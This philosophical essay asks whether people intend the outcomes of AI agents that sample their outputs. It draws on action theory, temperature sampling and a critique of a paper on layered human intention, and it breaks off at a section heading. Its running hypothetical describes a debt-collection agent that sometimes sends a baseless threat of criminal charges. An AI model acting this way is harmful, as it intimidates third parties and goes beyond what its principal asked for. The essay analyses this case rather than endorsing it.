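# When the outcomes of AI agents that act by sampling count as intended by the people who use them

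## What it means to intend an outcome, and how AI agents produce theirs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails or running code, and chooses many of the means itself. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Many agents use a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from instruction to result, and two runs of the same instruction can end differently.

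Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when people intend the results of their actions, and when they must answer for results they did not intend. AI agents complicate both questions because the user chooses the instruction, but a random draw partly determines what follows. Suppose Mara, who runs a small firm, tells an agent to get her overdue invoices paid. The agent nearly always sends polite reminders, but on each run there is a 2% chance that it threatens the debtor with criminal charges that nobody has grounds to bring. On one run it sends the threat, and the debtor pays. Whether Mara intended this outcome depends on what she knew and wanted, and on what "intended" means.

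### Intending, foreseeing and risking

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), introduced the subject under three headings: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. Mara may intend to clear her debts by Friday, she types her instruction intentionally, and she types it with the intention of getting paid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the field's main task is to explain how the three fit together.

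The American philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He calls the opposing view, that people do a thing intentionally only if they intend to do it, the Simple View, and argues against it with a video game. A skilled player steers a missile at a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. Now suppose he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, since it improves his chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first. On the Simple View he must have intended to hit it, and because he was trying just as hard for the second, he must have intended to hit that one too. But it is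 irrational to intend two things he knows he cannot do together, and his strategy is not irrational. Bratman concludes that the player hit the first target intentionally while intending only something close to that, such as to try for each target.

The argument depends on the view that intentions are parts of plans. A person can want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but would be making a mistake to intend both. Someone who intends an outcome also looks for means to it, as when a person who intends to run a race works out how to reach the track on time. Wanting requires neither consistency nor a search for means, so Mara could want a threat to go out without intending it. Hugh McCann objected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the argument multiplies states that resemble intention. A defender of the Simple View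 can instead say that the player does intend both hits, and that the demand for consistency can sometimes be overridden.

Philosophers also disagree about whether intending something requires expecting it. Paul Grice observed that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, and many philosophers hold that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. If they are right, nobody who knows the odds can intend an outcome with a 2% chance of happening on a single run. Bratman doubts that intention requires so strong a belief.

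Foreseeing a result is different from aiming at it. A marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his shoes does not normally intend to wear them down. One sign of this is that he gives no thought to how to do it. Yet if the shoes are a family heirloom and he notices the damage as he runs, Bratman would say that he wears them down intentionally. In a case that goes back to Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading is that he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Jeremy Bentham had earlier distinguished "directly" intentional consequences from those that are only "obliquely" intentional.

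The runner and the pumper both expect the result. Someone who only takes a risk believes the result is possible and may well think it unlikely. Mara is in this position on any one run if she knows the odds, although over enough runs at least one threat beces close to certain. We therefore cannot decide her case from the pumper's. Someone could hold that the pumper poisons the household intentionally, but hesitate to say the same if he had taken a one-in-fifty chance that the water was bad.

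A person can intend a result and get it without bringing it about intentionally, because the route from the intention to the result also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgets about it. He has fulfilled his intention by accident. Philosophers call the wrong sort of route a deviant causal chain.

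### One act under several descriptions

The philosopher Donald Davidson adopted Anscombe's idea that an act is intentional only under a description. In his example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson holds that these are three true descriptions of one action, which is intentional under the first two but not the third.

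The outcome of Mara's unlucky run also has several true descriptions: the debtor paid, the debtor paid after receiving a letter, and the debtor paid after receiving a false threat. Mara certainly intended the first. The question of whether she "intended the outcome" is unclear until someone picks a description, and much of the disagreement about such cases probably comes from people picking different ones.

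A description of an act can also be extended to include its effects. The man alerted the burglar, because flipping the switch had that effect. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect. Mara typed one sentence, but it is less obvious that she *threatened a debtor*, because the agent made its own choices in producing the letter from that sentence.

### Answerability, blame and liability

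Deciding whether Mara intended the outcome would not settle what she owes anyone. A person is answerable for an event if others can legitimately demand that they explain and justify it. A person is blameworthy if it is fitting to blame them, which requires more than answerability. A person is liable if the law requires them to compensate someone or exposes them to punishment.

Answerability, blame and liability do not always occur together. A restaurant owner whose guests fall ill owes them an explanation even if she took every precaution. She deserves blame if she ignored a broken fridge. Whether she must pay depends on local law, which may require payment even if she was not at fault. Blame does not always require intention either. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a drunk driver who accidentally injures or kills someone, whom most people blame without thinking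 he meant to hit anybody. So a finding that Mara did not intend the threat would not settle whether she is answerable, blameworthy or liable for it.

### How sampling produces an outcome

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token averages about 3.5 English characters for the company's Claude models. At each point the model gives every possible next token a score. Sampling, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes it, converts the model's output into a probability distribution and then draws one token from it. The conversion depends on a setting called temperature:

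p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of option i, T is the temperature, and p_i is the probability that the model picks that option. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all options makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher temperature narrows the gaps between the scores but never changes their order. In an example from Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, the leading candidate of three has a probability of 86.7% at temperature 0.5, 66.5% at 1 and 50.6% at 2.

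Suppose Mara's agent can continue in only two ways, with a polite reminder or a threat, and the reminder scores 3.9 higher. The formula then gives the threat a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(3.9/T)), so only the gap between the scores matters.

| Temperature | Gap divided by temperature | Chance of the threat | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.04% | 1 run in 2,400 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 2% | 1 run in 50 |
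| 2 | 1.95 | 12.5% | 1 run in 8 |

As the temperature T rises, the threat's probability increases towards one half, but the threat never becomes the more likely option. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the usual convention is to take the highest-scoring token.

By late 2026, many principals cannot set the temperature, so they cannot use it to choose how much risk to run. OpenAI, in *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model's reasoning is switched on, and reasoning cannot be switched off on GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. A principal in Mara's position would have to change the odds in other ways, such as through the wording of the instruction, the tools she gives the agent, or a rule that she reads each letter before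 it goes out.

A single fork is a simplification, because a real agent draws thousands of tokens in a run. The threat might result from an early plan to "escalate", or from how the agent reads a debtor's reply. Mara's 2% is best understood as the combined probability of all the paths that end in a threat. It is one entry in the run's outcome distribution, the list of possible results with the probability of each. Token sampling is only one source of variation in the results. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also considers changes in the environment, ambiguity in the instruction, and differences in strategy from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory, since an agent can reach the same result by different steps.

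An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated the same 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied on 18% of them for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady, Anthropic's Sonnet. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once in five runs and 12 every time. The estimates of this variation were also unsteady. Sonnet's results varied on about 25% of the larger set. The 50 tasks came from that set, so a random draw should have contained about 13 unstable tasks, but the second set of runs showed 23. Saying that Mara "knows the odds" therefore credits her with more knowledge than most principals have, since they would be working from a rough guess.

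### What kind of chance this is

Computers usually take their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who controls the seed and keeps everything else the same can repeat the draw. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to do this in SGLang, a program for running language models. Each request can carry its own seed, and the output then repeats even above temperature 0. The method slowed SGLang by about 34% on average.

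Thinking Machines Lab found that commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where no draw takes place. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the main reason is that the load on the server keeps changing, which changes how many requests it processes together, so other customers' traffic can alter Mara's letter.

The seed and the traffic are not fundamentally random. Given both, and the same inputs, Mara's run was going to produce the threat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* describes objective probabilities as those that depend on features of the world, as opposed to a person's evidence or degree of belief. Mara's 2% is partly objective, because about one run in fifty does end in a threat, but for this particular run it mostly reflects her inability to predict the outcome. Much the same is true of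 dice, and a gambler does not control them merely because physics determines how they land. Unlike the gambler, though, a principal can sometimes remove the uncertainty by fixing the seed or checking the output before it goes out.

### Four versions of Mara

What Mara knew, what she wanted and what she did can vary while the letter stays the same.

- HOPING: she knows the odds and wants the agent to send the threat.
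- ACCEPTING: she knows the odds, does not want the threat, and starts the run anyway.
- UNAWARE: she does not know that the agent ever sends threats.
- SELECTING: she has the agent generate many drafts, finds a threatening one and sends it.

HOPING, ACCEPTING and UNAWARE differ only in Mara's state of mind. The instruction, the agent and the odds are the same in all three, and an observer watching the screen could not tell them apart. In SELECTING, Mara also acts differently.

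SELECTING is the easiest to judge. The draft was a product of chance, but Mara saw the words when she sent them, and she sent them as a means of getting paid. She intended the threat and made it intentionally. In UNAWARE she did neither, like the man who alerted the burglar. She may still deserve blame if a few trial runs would have exposed the problem and she did none.

ACCEPTING is close to the case of the poisoned cistern, but with a large difference, since Mara expects the harm not to happen. HOPING is close to the video game case, because Mara and the player both want a result, doubt that it will come, and get it. But Bratman's conditions for the player hitting the target intentionally include that he hit it in the way he was trying to and that this depended on his skill. Mara started the run, but she got the result she wanted through a random draw rather than skill.

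## Whether an outcome reached by chance can be intentional

In HOPING, Mara wants the threat, starts a run with a one-in-fifty chance of producing it, and gets it. Some philosophers would deny that she threatened the debtor intentionally, because she succeeded by luck. Others would reply that she wanted a result, did something to bring it about, and got it, which is all that acting intentionally requires.

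### Why luck might rule intention out

A player pulls the lever of a fair slot machine, aiming for the jackpot, and wins it. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, argues that the player did not win intentionally. It would have sounded odd for the player to say beforehand, "I intend to win with this pull."

The philosophers Alfred Mele and Paul Moser tried to say what such cases lack. Their 1994 analysis, which Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, quotes in full, sets four conditions for doing something intentionally. In simpler words:

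1. The person does the thing, and doing it is an action.
2. In doing it, the person follows a plan that forms part of an intention, and the plan guides what they do.
3. Either (a) the thing comes about in roughly the way that the person's evidence made most likely, or (b) the person does it through a suitably reliable skill.
4. The person's way of doing it is suitably reliable in the circumstances, and this reliability depends on the person having reliable control over whether they succeed.

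The second condition deals with deviant causal chains. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to let another man fall, and the wish unnerves him so much that he loses his grip on the rope. The wish caused the fall, but no plan guided it. Di Nucci doubts that guidance by a plan can rescue theories that define action by its mental causes. He thinks these cases show that action needs control, and he bases his idea of control on Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver coasting downhill. The driver does nothing, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene.

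Mele and Moser support the third condition with a case that Shepherd retells in *The Shape of Agency* (2021). Ann hands out slips at a concert hall, blue for men and red for women, without looking at the slips. One slip in her pocket for blue slips is white litmus paper, which turns blue when a man touches it. He ends up with the right slip, but by a process that nothing in Ann's evidence suggested.

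The fourth condition excludes some lucky results even when they were likely. Mike throws two dice and wins $20 unless he gets a double six, so his chance of winning is 35 in 36, or about 97%. He wins, but Mele and Moser deny that he intentionally threw a winning roll, because he had no control over how the dice landed. They call this "statistically reliable luck". Kirley reaches the same conclusion about a game in which a player names a number and wins unless a die shows it.

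Mara in HOPING arguably meets condition 3(a), since the threat came about in the way she had evidence to expect, if one came at all. But she fails the fourth condition, both because a 2% chance is not reliable and because she had no control over the result of the draw.

Carlotta Pavese argues that the missing element is knowledge. In *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, Pavese says that a person can intentionally kill a neighbour by opening their gas stove overnight only if the person knows that the gas is likely to kill. In *Skills as Knowledge*, Pavese and Beddor argue that knowledge of the means guides every intentional action. This fits Gilbert Ryle's contrast between a clown and a klutz, who both tumble, although only the clown knows how to tumble and does it intentionally. It also fits some cases where the outcome was likely. In *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, Pavese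 and Henne describe someone who holds a lottery ticket, does not want to win, and loses as expected. Losing was nearly certain, yet it seems wrong to say that the ticket holder lost intentionally. Pavese and Henne explain this by saying that the ticket holder did not know how to lose.

Mara knows how to threaten a debtor, since she could write the letter herself. But in HOPING she does not use that knowledge. She knows how to start a run that might end in a threat, but knows of nothing in the run that would make it end that way.

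### Control as a success rate

Shepherd tries to define control without relying on an unexplained idea of luck or skill. He measures a person's control over a goal by how often they would achieve it, when acting on a plan to do so, across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. If Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 such circumstances and hits it 11 times, his degree of control is 0.11. On this account, acting intentionally requires exercising enough control in carrying out a good enough plan. A batter who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run does not have enough control, because he would nearly always miss if the pitch or his swing varied slightly.

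Shepherd therefore disagrees with Mele and Moser about Mike's dice. He compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. Nash can sometimes improve his chances by concentrating, but after he has done all he can, he still misses some shots. Shepherd argues that reliability is the most we can ask of anyone, and that most intentional actions include steps with fixed odds and hidden details that nobody can interfere with. He admits that this view is unintuitive in the case of dice.

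On Shepherd's account, then, the trouble with HOPING is that 2% is too low, and it does not matter that the result came from a draw. He discusses a similar case in which a person succeeds 4% of the time and the successes differ from the failures only in the result. He says that the causal route to success is perfectly normal, but that the success still owes something to luck.

But the success rate cannot be all that matters. Bill's rate of 11% is lower than the 17% chance of rolling a six, yet it is much more natural to say that he hit the bullseye intentionally than that someone rolled a six intentionally. Shepherd can point to Bill's other throws. Out of 100, 46 land within one inch of the bullseye and 82 within five inches, so they cluster around his target. Rolls of a die do not cluster around six, and Mara's runs do not cluster around threats, because a polite reminder is not close to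 being a threat.

Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, objects that Shepherd conflates the probability of success with its robustness. Probability is how often an attempt works in similar situations, while robustness is whether it would still have worked in increasingly different circumstances. For example, a lottery ticket that matches five numbers out of six was very likely to lose, but the loss was not robust, because the ticket would have won if one ball had turned a few degrees further.

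An AI agent's result can also be robust but improbable. Suppose that Mara's software always uses the same seed for its random draws, that she does not know this, and that the seed happens to lead to a threat. If she repeats the run tomorrow with nothing else changed, the threat will appear again, so the result is robust against a change of day. Across all the seeds the software might have used, however, the probability of a threat is still 2%. Her success rate is therefore 100% if we hold the seed fixed and 2% if we let it vary.

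Hales was criticising a 2014 version of Shepherd's account. In his later book, Shepherd recommends measuring control separately for each set of circumstances, and he does not expect a clear verdict in every case. This partly answers the objection, but it also means there may be no single answer to whether Mara controlled the outcome. In this example we should probably let the seed vary when measuring her control, because she neither chose it nor knew about it.

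### Why long odds might not matter

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action is the causal theory, which says that something counts as an intentional action because of its causal connection to certain mental states. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, defends the underlying idea that nobody can understand what it is to act for a reason without the ordinary notion of cause. This idea doesn't require the result to be likely, because a desire can cause an unlikely result as well as a likely one.

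In Davidson's best-known example of doubtful success, a man writes heavily on a stack of carbon paper, intending to make ten legible copies. He has no confidence that the marks are going all the way through. If they are, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally.

Two philosophers who follow Anscombe, Michael Thompson and Will Small, reply that the verdict depends on whether the man can check the stack afterwards and redo any copies that failed. If he can, ending up with ten is no accident. But if he has only one attempt, they say, his success is like winning the lottery and is not intentional.

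Kirley thinks they are confusing a surprise with a fluke. A dancer with stage fright may expect to get a step wrong, but if she has learned the step and performs it well, she does it intentionally. Unlike the lottery winner, the copier who succeeds on his only attempt likewise shows an ability to make ten copies at once, which he could use again in similar circumstances.

If Kirley is right, the example of the carbon copier is of limited help in Mara's case. It shows that a person can act intentionally while doubting that they will succeed. But the copier's doubts may be mistaken, since he may be pressing hard enough to succeed, whereas Mara's chance of success really is 2%.

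Gilbert Harman's sniper, from *Practical Reasoning* (1976), is a better match, because he has good reason for his doubts. He shoots at a distant soldier, knowing he will probably miss. Harman says that if he hits, he kills the soldier intentionally. But the sniper's aim affects where the bullet goes. Ronald Butler removed most of that influence in a problem he set for readers of the journal *Analysis* in 1977, which *The Butler problem revisited* (Nadelhoffer, 2004) discusses. Brown puts one cartridge into a six-chambered revolver, spins the chamber, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger, hoping to kill him. The gun fires and Smith dies. Brown had one chance in six and could do nothing to improve it once he had loaded the gun, but most people would say he killed Smith intentionally.

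Bratman's video-game player shows how someone can aim at a result they do not expect. He lets each target guide what he does, but his other plans do not depend on hitting it. If Mara were aiming at a threat, she would probably do more than start the run. She might change her wording to make a threat more likely, check whether one went out, and try again if it did not. If she would do none of these things, she is hoping for a threat rather than aiming at one.

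There is also a practical reason to accept that an unlikely outcome can be intentional. If long odds made a killing unintentional, a murderer could avoid killing intentionally by loading only one of a revolver's six chambers. A company could similarly protect itself by adding a random step to whatever it wanted done.

Philosophers who think luck excludes intention can reply that Brown still intentionally loaded the gun, aimed it at Smith and pulled the trigger, and that he deserves blame whether or not he killed Smith intentionally. Nadelhoffer reports Mele's suggestion that people misjudge such cases because they assume that anyone to blame for a result must have brought it about intentionally. That assumption is false, since drunk drivers are to blame for deaths they cause unintentionally. However, reminding survey participants of one such driver hardly changed their answers about a killing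 by chance.

The causal theory must also restrict how the desire leads to the result. Di Nucci describes a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but wakes a herd of wild pigs that tramples the enemy to death. The man wanted his enemy dead, chose shooting as the means, and caused the death by shooting. Yet he did not kill his enemy intentionally, because the way the death happened had nothing to do with his plan. Davidson once hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action, but later concluded that he could not do so without appealing to the notion of intention.

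### Kraemer's puzzle

Butler compared the revolver with a die. If Brown hopes to roll a six and does so, we do not say he rolled it intentionally, although his chance was also one in six. Mele and Steven Sverdlik pointed out that the comparison is unfair because killing Smith was Brown's end, while rolling a six is usually a means to winning a game. The philosopher Eric Kraemer had already made the problem more precise in 1978 by comparing a means and an end within a single case.

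In *Luck and intentional action*, the psychologist Tadeg Quillien discusses a case in which Joan wants to kill Bill. She can pull a lever that opens one of ten boxes in his room at random. Box eight contains poison and the rest are empty. Joan pulls the lever, box eight opens, and Bill dies. Many people say that Joan intentionally killed Bill but deny that she intentionally opened box eight. This is puzzling because Bill dies if and only if box eight opens, so both results had a one in ten chance, and Joan wanted both.

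Kraemer's own explanation was that Joan has more control over the end than over the means. A person can decide whether to play a game of dice, but after throwing the die they cannot avoid the number that comes up. E. J. Lowe objected that this does not distinguish the two results, because Joan could have prevented both the death and the opening of box eight by leaving the lever alone.

Pavese and Henne replace control with know-how. Joan knows a way to kill Bill, which is to pull the lever and have box eight open, but she knows no way to get box eight to open. This explains the difference, but it relies on a generous idea of knowing how. Someone who knows that the right combination opens a safe, but does not know the combination, does not know how to open the safe. Joan seems to be in much the same position with Bill. Pavese and Henne can reply that know-how comes in degrees and that Joan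 has more of it for the killing than for the box. But then a rather small amount of know-how would make the killing intentional.

Florian Cova and colleagues think that "intentionally" has two senses, one meaning that the person wanted to do the thing and the other that they had control over it. We hear "Joan intentionally killed Bill" in the first sense and "Joan intentionally opened box eight" in the second. But Joan wanted box eight to open too, so Cova and colleagues have to explain why we change senses between the two sentences. Anscombe warned more generally that when we are tempted to speak of different senses of a word that is clearly not ambiguous, we may understand little about the concept.

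Nadelhoffer suggested that, in morally neutral cases, the concept of intentional action applies more readily to ends than to means. This treats the pattern as a basic fact rather than explaining it. It would also need a restriction, because most ordinary means are also intentional. Someone who flips a switch to light a room, for example, flips the switch intentionally.

Lowe thought that the die and the revolver were parallel, that neither result was intentional, and that we call the killing intentional only because it is wrong. Butler had called this kind of moral explanation "nonsense", since Brown could just as well have shot a bottle intentionally in the same way. Lowe's explanation also rejects a judgement that most people make with confidence, and it cannot explain why people draw a similar contrast between winning a game and rolling the six that wins it.

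Quillien proposes that we judge a result intentional when there is a strong causal link between the person's desire for it and the result. One sign of a strong link is that the result would not have happened without the desire. Another is that the link is robust, meaning that the desire would still have led to the result in slightly different circumstances. If Joan had not wanted to kill Bill, she would have left the lever alone and he would have lived. But if she had not wanted box eight to open, she might have pulled the lever hoping for box three and opened box eight by chance. So her desire to kill Bill is more clearly a cause of his death than her desire for box eight is a cause of the box opening.

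However, this comparison depends on what we imagine Joan wanting instead. She wanted box eight only because it held the poison. If we imagine that she did not want Bill dead, and so did not want box eight, she would not have pulled the lever, and the difference disappears. Quillien's experiments also only partly supported the explanation. When the story was morally neutral, participants still rated the end slightly more intentional than the means, but they did not rate the desire for the end as more of a cause than the desire for the means.

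A last explanation, which Quillien attributes to Blumberg and Hawthorne, is that we compare each result with different alternatives. We compare Bill's death with his survival, and pulling the lever made death more likely. But we compare box eight with the other nine boxes, and pulling the lever made no box more likely than another. The weakness of this explanation is that it depends on how finely we divide the alternatives. If we counted Bill's survival as nine separate results, one for each empty box, pulling the lever would not have made his death more likely than any of the others.

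All of these explanations have problems, so we cannot use Kraemer's puzzle to decide between the two views. It does show that we can reach different verdicts about two results of a single lucky act, even when the results were equally likely. Joan wants Bill dead, so the wrong she does is her end. Mara's end is to get paid, which is innocent, and the threat is only her means. If it is right to deny that Joan intentionally opened box eight, it may also be right to deny that Mara intentionally threatened the debtor, which is awkward because the threat is the harmful part of what she did.

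### What the two views say about HOPING

If luck excludes intention, Mara did not threaten the debtor intentionally. Mele and Moser would say that a single draw with a 2% chance of producing a threat is unreliable, Pavese that it does not use any know-how about producing threats, and Shepherd that it gives Mara very little control.

If long odds do not matter, the answer depends on why Mara started the run, which the description of HOPING leaves open. Suppose that she would otherwise have sent the reminders herself, and used the agent only because it might send a threat. She then chose the run as a means to the threat, like Brown pulling the trigger, and the threat came about in the way she had in mind. On this view she threatened the debtor intentionally. But suppose that she wanted her invoices paid and would have used the agent anyway. Her hope then had no effect, because she would have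 typed the same instruction without it and the threat would have been just as likely. A theory that requires the desire to cause the result should not count this threat as intentional.

Mara's aim in HOPING is therefore harder to establish than Brown's in the revolver case. Brown had no other reason to point a gun at Smith and pull the trigger, so his act is good evidence of what he wanted. Mara's instruction to collect overdue invoices has an obvious innocent purpose, so showing that she aimed to have the agent threaten someone would take other evidence, such as a message in which she says she chose this agent because it sometimes frightens people.

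### Whether choosing among many drafts restores control

In SELECTING, Mara has the agent write many drafts, finds a threatening one and sends it. If each draft has a 2% chance of containing a threat, independently of the others, the chance that none of n drafts contains one is 0.98^n. The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.98^n

| Number of drafts | Chance of at least one threat | Average number of threats |
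|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 35 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 150 | 95% | 3 |
| 228 | 99% | 4.6 |

With 150 drafts, Mara is more likely to get a threatening draft than Nash is to make a free throw. On Shepherd's account, she has a high degree of control over whether she gets one. Mele and Moser might not accept this, because Mike's dice gave him an even better chance and they still called his success luck.

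The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports their caution. Billions of mercenaries hunt one person, who fights so well that each attempt on her life will almost certainly fail. With so many attempts, one is likely to succeed, but if it does so for reasons unrelated to her skills, her death is still bad luck. Likewise, if the 87th of Mara's drafts contains the threat, it was luck that this draft did, even though some draft was very likely to.

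The threat in SELECTING would be intentional even if Mara had asked for only one draft. Suppose that this draft happens to be a threat, and that she reads it and sends it. She had only a 2% chance of getting it, but she threatens the debtor intentionally. She knows what the letter says, she could delete it, and she knows how to send a letter. On both views, her threat is intentional because the luck came before her decision to send the letter.

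Now suppose Mara has the agent write to 150 different debtors and reads none of the letters. The chance of at least one threat is again 95%, but each debtor's chance of receiving one is still 2%, and she has no influence over who does. On Shepherd's account, she may have enough control over whether *somebody* receives a threat, if that was her goal, but not over whether any particular debtor does.

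With 150 drafts, Mara can plan to send a threat. She can decide in the morning to send one by the afternoon and reasonably expect to do it, whereas with one draft she can send a threat only if she happens to get one. So if she asked for 150 drafts in order to find a threat, she already intended to threaten the debtor when she gave the instruction. If she wanted a choice of polite wordings and came across a threat she liked, she formed the intention only when she saw it.

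Mara does not have to read the drafts herself to have this control. Suppose she has a second program pick the most menacing of the 150 drafts and send it. She never sees the letter, but the result depends on what she asked for, since the program would have sent a polite letter if she had asked for the politest draft. Mike lacks this control because nothing he does makes one roll more likely than another. Mara would be threatening the debtor intentionally, although she might not intend the particular threat of criminal charges.

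The 95% figure also holds only if the drafts are independent. Mara's 2% may be an average over many debtors. Suppose the agent never threatens four-fifths of them and threatens the remaining fifth in 10% of drafts. The average is still 2%, but a batch of 150 drafts to one debtor would almost certainly contain a threat if that debtor were in the remaining fifth, and would contain none otherwise. Only about 20% of batches across all her debtors would contain a threat. Mara would then have much less control than the formula suggests, and might not know that she did.

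### How sampling compares with other kinds of chance

Neither view depends on where the unpredictability comes from. A gust of wind, a spinning chamber and a sampled token can all give a person a 2% chance of success, and it would be strange if the same odds counted differently because a computer produced them. If sampling matters, it must be because it affects something the views do depend on, such as control or knowledge.

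One such thing is how far a person can influence the odds. A marksman can steady his hand, but Mike can do nothing to affect his dice. Mara is somewhere in between, because she cannot influence the draw but can change the probabilities by changing the instruction. If she adds "frighten them if you have to" and the chance of a threat rises from 2% to 60%, she is doing something like the carbon copier when he presses harder. She can also get better at this with practice, which nobody can do with fair dice. However, such influence should not be a requirement. Shepherd cites an argument by Joshua Gert, who imagines someone setting off a device that has a 92% chance of killing another person. The person who sets it off cannot change that chance, but if the victim dies, the killing is obviously intentional.

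Sampling also differs from most physical chance because people can often inspect the result before it takes effect. By the time a marksman learns where his bullet went, it has already landed. A sampled letter has no effect on the debtor until something sends it, so Mara can read it before deciding what to do with it. She can also easily sample another. These two abilities make SELECTING possible, and a principal loses them when the agent sends its letters without waiting for approval.

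Finally, a person who has the seed can sometimes repeat a sampled result exactly. Suppose that Mara runs the agent on her own computer and it accidentally produces a threat, which had a 2% chance of happening. She then finds that the software has recorded the seed. If she repeats the run with that seed to send the letter a second time, she knows what it will say and can reliably control the result. She would then be threatening the debtor intentionally on either view, although the agent would be making exactly the same draws as before.

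## The view that principals intend the range of outcomes they set up

Mara chooses to start each run, but not which letter goes out. On one view, anyone who knowingly sets up a range of possible outcomes intends whichever one happens. If so, it does not matter that a threat was unlikely, because she intended the whole range.

Hilbert (*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, PNAS, October 2026) makes a related argument about responsibility, tracing every AI output back to choices that people made on purpose. But he concedes that people rarely intend the harmful output itself, so his argument supports a weaker claim than the view above.

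### Five layers of choices

Developers of a machine learning system choose an objective function, a formula that scores the system's performance. A training procedure then adjusts the system to score well, so developers do not write out the rules it follows. Hilbert infers that every such system contains a human intention before it learns anything. He also counts the choices that people make later, which gives five layers of intention.

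| Layer | What people choose | Who chooses | Mara's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What the system optimises for | Investors, developers | None |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, design, corrections to behaviour | Developers | None |
| 2. Deployment | Standing instructions, safeguards, audience | Providers, deployers | The agent's tools and any approval rule |
| 3. User interaction | The particular request | Users | Her instruction |
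| 4. Duty of care | Whether to monitor and correct the system in use | Users, operators | Whether she checks what it sends |

On this account, an output combines the intentions from all the layers. People bear more responsibility if their intention was more specific to the output, or if they could more easily have foreseen it. Hilbert thinks the chain of intentions would break only if a system could replace its own objective function with one that did not derive from people, and he says no existing system can. He cites recent lawsuits against AI companies as support, and discloses that he has testified as an expert in such cases.

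The intentions in this chain can have very little to do with the result. Most language models first learn to predict the next token. The people who chose that objective wanted a system that writes fluently, and probably never thought about debtors. A knife is also the product of deliberate choices, but that does not show its maker intended a stabbing.

### The die

Hilbert compares an AI system to a die. Someone who makes a one-sided die knows which face will come up, so he intends that result. Someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the distribution but not any particular roll. If a roll does harm, he may have been reckless or negligent, depending on what he could foresee. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, which its developers have weighted through training. In Hilbert's view, people can therefore still be culpable when outputs are random, but for their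 choice of distribution rather than for the single output.

He then imagines that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage, and puts the chance of this at 0.01%. The chance is actually (1/6)^4, or about 0.08%, because any number does the damage, so the first roll can be anything and only the other four have to match it. His figure is roughly the chance of rolling one particular number five times, which is (1/6)^5, or 0.013%. The error does not affect his argument, but a warning based on his figure would understate the risk almost eightfold.

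Hilbert thinks such a warning could shift responsibility from the die's maker to the person who rolls it. Mara in ACCEPTING is like a user who has read the warning. She did not make the die, but she can change its weighting a little through her instruction.

The analogy conflates how well someone can predict a result with whether they are aiming at it. Brown could not predict whether his six-chamber revolver would fire, but he was certainly trying to kill Smith. The man pumping poisoned water knew what would happen but was not aiming at it. The number of sides on the die affects only how predictable the result is.

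### Why choosing a range is not intending everything in it

A person can choose a distribution without intending every result it might produce. Suppose a radio producer fills a playlist with songs he likes and sets it to shuffle. Whichever song comes on, he meant it to be played at some point, because he added the songs in order to play them. The playlist also contains a damaged file that produces a burst of noise, which he knows about but leaves in because removing it would take an hour. If the noise goes out, he did not intend it, even though he chose the playlist and knew the file was on it, because he did not keep the file in order to play it. The threat in ACCEPTING is like the noise.

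Bratman's argument about the two linked video games raises a further problem for this view. If choosing a range meant intending everything in it, Mara would intend her letter to be a polite reminder and also intend it to be a threat. She knows it cannot be both, so her intentions would be irrational. But starting a run that could end in several ways is not irrational.

A defender of the view could reply that Mara intends only that one or other of the results happen. This avoids the contradiction, but the view no longer shows that she intended the threat, because a person who intends to travel by train or bus has not yet formed an intention to take the bus.

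Hilbert also quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". This implies that Mara intends the threat if it is her means of getting paid, as it is in SELECTING. In ACCEPTING, however, her means is starting the run, and a polite letter would have suited her better.

### Whether foreseeing the category is enough

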